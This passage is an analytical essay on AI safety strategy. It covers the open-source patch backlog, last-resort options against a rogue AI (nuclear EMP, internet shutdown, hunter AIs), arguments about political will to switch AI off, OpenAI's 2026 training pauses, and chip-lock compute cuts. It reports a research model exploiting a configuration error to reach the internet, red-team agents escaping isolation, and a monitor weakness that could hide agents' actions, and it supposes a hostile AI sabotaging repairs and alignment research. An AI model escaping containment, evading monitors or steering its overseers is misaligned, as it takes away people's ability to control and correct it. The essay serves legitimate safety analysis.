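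This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic had reported 3,225 of the flaws without an independent check, so some may not be real, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Many of the flaws are also minor. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, though that average presumably covers only flaws that had already been repaired, which would tend to be the easier ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

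Companies repair their own code much faster. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model. Companies seem to be faster mostly because they have paid staff who know the code and can change it without asking anyone, so a government that wanted to use a year's delay well could start by paying open-source maintainers.

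Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been repaired and that the company was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found only 202 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger when its dashboard showed 421. He also found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that serious. If Claude exaggerates this much, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but many of the flaws that Glasswing has removed were also less dangerous than they looked.

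A repair also protects nobody until people install it. In February 2026, programmers corrected an error in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, but they didn't know attackers could exploit it and didn't release a new version at the time. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the danger months later while testing its own defences, and that an updated version came out only after that. The Decoder describes a case in which corrected Firefox code was public 18 days before users received the corrected browser. An AI can work out an attack from the public correction in far less time than that.

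Even after a hostile superintelligence exists, repairs should slow down any copy that has to break in from outside, provided that a person or a trustworthy AI makes them. That condition may become hard to meet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If those models were misaligned, the systems making the repairs would be helping the attacker.

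### Cutting off a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against an AI that has already spread to computers around the world and threatens the survival of humanity or the US government. It considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Their electromagnetic pulses would produce sudden high voltages in wires, which can destroy electronics. At full strength, a pulse would put about 500 volts on an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may protect their machines to a similar degree. Each warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland,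 so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads.

Other nuclear powers might mistake this for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, people would have wrecked the power grids and communications they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI, which might include shielded robots or backup copies. Vermeer thinks the option is probably not viable.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though hospitals, banks and power companies now depend on it. One approach is to disable the central servers of the domain name system, the directory that converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run these servers and nine have their headquarters in the United States, which makes them the easiest part of the internet for one government to reach. But other networks keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would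 keep working for about a day. An AI could also avoid needing the directory by storing the numerical addresses in advance.

The United States could instead try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic. Most of them are probably based abroad, and Vermeer suspects that a capable AI could set up its own routes through smaller networks. Physically disconnecting everything would mean shutting off over a thousand exchange points, more than 600 undersea cables, satellites and many private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but slower connections would survive. In each case the shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this without the internet.

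The third option is to send other AI programs after the rogue AI. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves across the world's computers and use up the processing time that the rogue AI needs. Others would hunt it down and delete it. A hunter could have a large advantage if it had whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI was scavenging for machines. However, people may have to loosen their control over a hunter for it to win, and it might then go rogue itself. Vermeer finds these tools more promising than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

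He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a crisis is far more important than planning to survive one. His assumptions make the problem especially hard because they rule out both help from other countries and local measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres. He expects more options to be available if governments plan together beforehand.

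Delay could allow time for that planning. Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, advise governments to agree on a definition of losing control of an AI, track large computing resources, and set up safe ways for employees of AI companies to report problems. They want companies to write escalation procedures and practise them. Governments can start practising now. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

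None of this advice requires a new invention, and a determined government could probably follow much of it within a year. Agreements between rival countries would presumably take longer. If an AI had already spread, people would have very little time to start, and it might be reading their messages or advising some of the officials involved. So extra time would help with containment mostly if it came before the emergency, though a plan already in place could still be carried out during one.

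### Agreeing to switch it off

People also have to decide to use whatever switch they have. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that they probably won't. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, but the essay belongs to a series in which writers speak for themselves and not for the institute.

The essay starts by explaining why people give AI more control. Two investment firms might have equally good AIs, but one has a team that studies every trade before approving it, while the other follows its AI's advice at once. If the AIs trade better than people, the second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The same pressure applies wherever checking an AI's work slows it down. Organisations also tend to adopt the best AI they can afford, so the first AI capable of threatening humanity will probably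 already be running important parts of the economy.

Removing AI would then be painful. If a hospital saves a hundred patients a week without AI and two hundred with it, a proposal to go back looks like letting a hundred people die every week. Experts would disagree about whether the danger was real, and some would argue that one more improvement was surely safe. The writer expects gridlock while the companies keep improving their systems.

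To show how hard it is to turn things off, the essay describes a plan to honour Thomas Edison after his death in 1931 by cutting electric power across the United States for two minutes. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and Americans settled for voluntarily dimming their lights for one minute. The writer grants that a tribute is a weaker motive than survival, but points out that the dispute over Edison didn't depend on anyone believing in an invisible threat.

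The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test, and it partly contradicts the essay. In early 2020, many governments closed schools and businesses within weeks, at enormous cost and with no global authority to coordinate them. Rival governments that agreed on little else made similar decisions. But people could see the hospitals filling up, and a patient AI would avoid causing anything so visible. A shutdown against an AI that can move between countries also has to happen nearly everywhere at once, whereas each country that closed its schools got some benefit whatever its neighbours did.

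If the essay is right about dependence, delay would also make AI harder to switch off, because hospitals, banks and armies would connect more of their work to it during a 13-month postponement. Hardening could help if it included keeping essential services able to run without AI. A hospital that regularly practised working by hand would lose less by disconnecting, so it would have less reason to resist.

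### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it immediately halted research uses of its best models that could run code or reach the internet, then decided one by one which could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training that uses feedback to change a model's behaviour) on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new safety requirements.

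During the first pause, engineers isolated the programs that models write, so that one break-in wouldn't open a route to the internet. They removed shared services that an agent might exploit and cut the number of accounts with lasting privileges. They also monitored more of the models' work, partly with detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August, waiting for engineers to move them to safer systems. Safety research had priority.

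The second pause began about three weeks after the largest run restarted, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its new defences. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape from isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no trivially easy way to escape undetected by its monitors.

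This was a good use of 11 days, but OpenAI's need for it suggests that the first pause ended too soon. In a pilot review earlier in the year, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this.

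The pauses show that a warning can lead to restraint without any international agreement. They aren't evidence against the argument in MIRI's essay, because OpenAI stopped only work that outsiders wouldn't miss. OpenAI stressed that the August pause covered only some research and training and none of the products its customers use. No hospital had to give up an AI it relied on, and the models weren't capable enough to argue effectively for their own release from confinement, if they wanted that at all.

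A company also loses little ground to its rivals by pausing briefly. If the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months, a company that stops alone for two weeks falls behind by a factor of about 1.08, while one that stops alone for two years falls behind by a factor of 64. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop the development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, but that promise would be much harder to keep for years than for weeks. OpenAI also judges for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

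### Holding AI back for years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed this problem in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for "an extra year or two", and wanted AI companies to coordinate their pace and governments to cooperate, so that no company would have to fall behind alone. Hardening might gain about that much time in the more hopeful calculations, but Amodei wants the extra time before the most dangerous systems exist.

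In his second essay on defensive acceleration, from January 2025, Buterin proposed a way to enforce a slowdown of about that length. He suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thought a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

One version would put a lock in every industrial AI chip. The chip would keep running only if it received new digital signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies couldn't quietly exempt a favoured country. Personal computers would have no lock, which is one reason Buterin doesn't aim for a 100 per cent cut.

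A project that lost 90 per cent of its chips would need ten months to do a month's computing, and one that lost 99 per cent would need more than eight years. Better algorithms would shorten both periods, and a company could evade the cut by hoarding chips without locks. Chips already sold don't have these locks, so it might take several years of production before chips with locks provided most of the world's computing power.

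If the locks were in place, this plan might still work after a hostile superintelligence appeared. Digital signatures are close to a hard barrier, and the AI's chips would stop within a week if any of the three bodies refused to sign. To keep running, the AI would have to persuade or deceive all three, find a flaw in the locks, or already own enough chips without locks. A trusted AI like Agent-5 might not find it very hard to persuade them. But people would have the advantage by default, because the AI would need their active approval every week.

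The longest delay, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, would give researchers a decade to work on alignment, which means making AIs pursue the goals people intend. That would also be enough time to refit buildings and replace a lot of old software. The plan works by delaying the creation of superintelligence, so it depends on the American and Chinese governments acting before anyone has built one.

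Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has objected that such a pause would be fragile. An agreement with a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year has an 81 per cent chance of lasting two years but only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten. Even with a 5 per cent yearly risk, its chance of lasting ten years is only 60 per cent. The yearly risk could easily be higher than 5 per cent between two governments that change leaders, suspect each other of cheating and stand to gain a great deal by being first.

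If companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms during a six-year pause, whoever broke the agreement could use all of that progress at once, and AI might then advance much faster than if nobody had paused. Limits on the chips themselves, like Buterin's, would make the jump smaller. But even if the agreement collapsed after six years, researchers and builders would have had that time to work, and if they had used it well, the world would be harder to attack when the race resumed.

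Nobody knows how long alignment research will take. Kokotajlo expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months, which is a low minimum if the methods already exist. If they don't, ten years might not be enough. Buterin's and Amodei's year or two would be useful if researchers were close to an answer, or if it gave them time to find out that they weren't.

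### Time needed and time gained

At recent rates of progress, making every route of attack ten times harder gains defenders ten to sixteen months. The table compares this with the time these plans need. The last column shows how many times harder attacks would have to become to gain that much time, assuming a doubling time of four months. The figure for shutdown plans is a rough guess.

| Use of the time | Time it needs | Compared with 10 to 16 months | How much harder attacks must become to gain that time |
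|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing one serious software flaw | About two weeks, plus installation | Fits easily | 8% |
| A round of security work at one AI company | 11 days to two weeks | Fits easily | 6% to 8% |
| Shutdown plans shared by several countries | Probably a year or more | Might fit | 8 times or more |
| A cut in world computing power | One to two years, after years of preparation | Fits at the lower end, without the preparation | 8 to 64 times |
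| Repairing the known open-source flaws at the pace of autumn 2026 | About three and a half years | Roughly three to four times too long | About 1,400 times |
| Delaying superintelligence until 2040 | Ten years | About eight to twelve times too long | About a billion times |

Nobody could make every kind of attack a billion times harder, so hardening can't replace a long slowdown. But a slowdown would make hardening more valuable. If it lengthened the doubling time from four months to twelve, making attacks ten times harder would gain 40 months instead of 13. That would be almost enough time to repair the whole list of known open-source flaws, even at the present pace. This is a good reason to favour both, as Buterin does.

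The table applies to postponement, before an attack starts. Once it has started, defenders may have only hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardened network took about 15 hours, while disabling the internet's directory would take roughly a day to have much effect. By then, defenders can only carry out decisions they have already made, such as a company's rule for stopping a run or a lock that shuts down chips when nobody signs.

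### Before and after a superintelligence exists

Both camps want more time before anyone builds a superintelligence. During that time, people can do all the work in the table using AIs that are too weak to deceive them reliably, and can abandon a bad plan and try another.

Most hardening doesn't gain this kind of time, because filters in schools and better software in power stations don't stop a company from training a more capable model. Hardening the AI companies themselves is an exception. OpenAI said its new security requirements caused great cost and delays to its most advanced research. Protecting a leading model against theft also stops a less careful rival from getting it early. If every company had to meet such requirements before a large training run, hardening would slow the arrival of superintelligence as well as its attack.

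The dispute is over the time that hardening gains afterwards. People would then be trying to do the same work while something much more capable than them tried to prevent it. It could contribute flawed repairs, get officials who trusted it to argue against a shutdown, and steer alignment research towards methods that would fail to detect its motives. Kokotajlo thinks this would spoil nearly all the uses of a delay, because the AI would be involved in every one of them.

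Buterin's side has an answer if other capable AIs remain trustworthy, because people could use them to check repairs and advise governments. Another year might then let people find a flaw in the attacker's plans or deploy a better defence. If the only AI good enough to help is the hostile one, people would be limited to work they could finish without it. They could still disconnect a data centre or install a filter whose design they had checked years before, but they would be very unlikely to solve alignment in the remaining months.

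There may also be a period between the two, when misaligned AIs can do serious harm but can't yet take over. OpenAI's agents did enough damage in July to make the company stop and rebuild its defences, and they couldn't prevent this. Time gained in such a period is worth nearly as much as time gained earlier, as long as people recognise which period they are in.
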